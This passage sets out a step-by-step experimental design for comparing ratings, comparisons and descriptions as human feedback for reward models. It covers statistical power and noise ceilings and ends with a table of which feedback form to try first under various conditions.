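1. Choose one pool of recorded behaviour for every form of feedback. Let people judge it by their own preferences, not by a reward function they have been given.
2. Collect held-out comparisons from everyone before any other feedback. Repeat some pairs, and include pairs that separate features which usually occur together.
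3. Assign people at random to ratings, comparisons or descriptions, and give every group the same number of minutes. Count the time for instructions, watching and typing. Record the engineers' preparation separately.
4. Train a reward model on each group's feedback with the same network, the same effort spent on tuning and several random seeds.
5. Measure how well each model predicts the held-out comparisons.
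6. Train a policy with each reward model, using the same amount of computation.
7. Show people runs from the different policies side by side, in random order and without labels. Include situations that weren't in the recordings.

Having everyone try all the forms of feedback saves money, but people who have just done an exhausting task may do badly on the next one, and explaining a choice may change later choices. Using a separate group for each form avoids both problems but requires more participants. If too few people are available, the designer can vary the order of the forms and leave a day between sessions.

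The repeated pairs show the highest accuracy a model could reach. If people reverse their choice on 15% of repeats because of random mistakes, about 8% of their individual answers are mistakes. Even a perfect reward model would then predict only about 92% of the held-out choices. With 200 held-out comparisons, a measured accuracy of 75% is uncertain by about plus or minus 6 points, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

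The last step needs about as many judgements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a policy that people prefer 60% of the time, the designer needs roughly 200 independent judgements. A hundred answers from each of two people wouldn't be enough, since they might share an unusual taste. The runs being judged should also come from several separately trained policies, because one lucky training run could decide the result.

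Two additions would make the test more informative. The designer can train models on the first 5, 10 and 20 minutes of feedback as well as on all of it, which would show whether comparisons hold up better when feedback is scarce. If a language model interprets the descriptions, the test should also include a version in which it writes a reward from the task description alone, so that any advantage over that version can be attributed to people's feedback.

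Until a designer has run such a test, the evidence so far suggests these starting points:

| Conditions | Form to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People can see which behaviour is better but can't say why | Comparisons | They need no words and no list of features |
| Behaviour arrives one piece at a time, or may all be bad | Ratings | A comparison can't show whether either option is acceptable |
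| Clips are short and easy to judge | Comparisons | Asking for reasons would take up most of the session |
| Responses are long and slow to read | Comparisons with marked passages and reasons | The reasons add little to the reading time |
| A few nameable, measurable features matter in many places | Descriptions, plus some comparisons | Descriptions identify the features, and comparisons show the trade-offs |
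| The possible settings are few and already known | A questionnaire | It was the quickest method for the kitchen robot |
| Answering many questions would exhaust the person | Free remarks | One remark can cover several settings |
| The person can't see the features the robot uses | Demonstrations | The person doesn't have to name anything |
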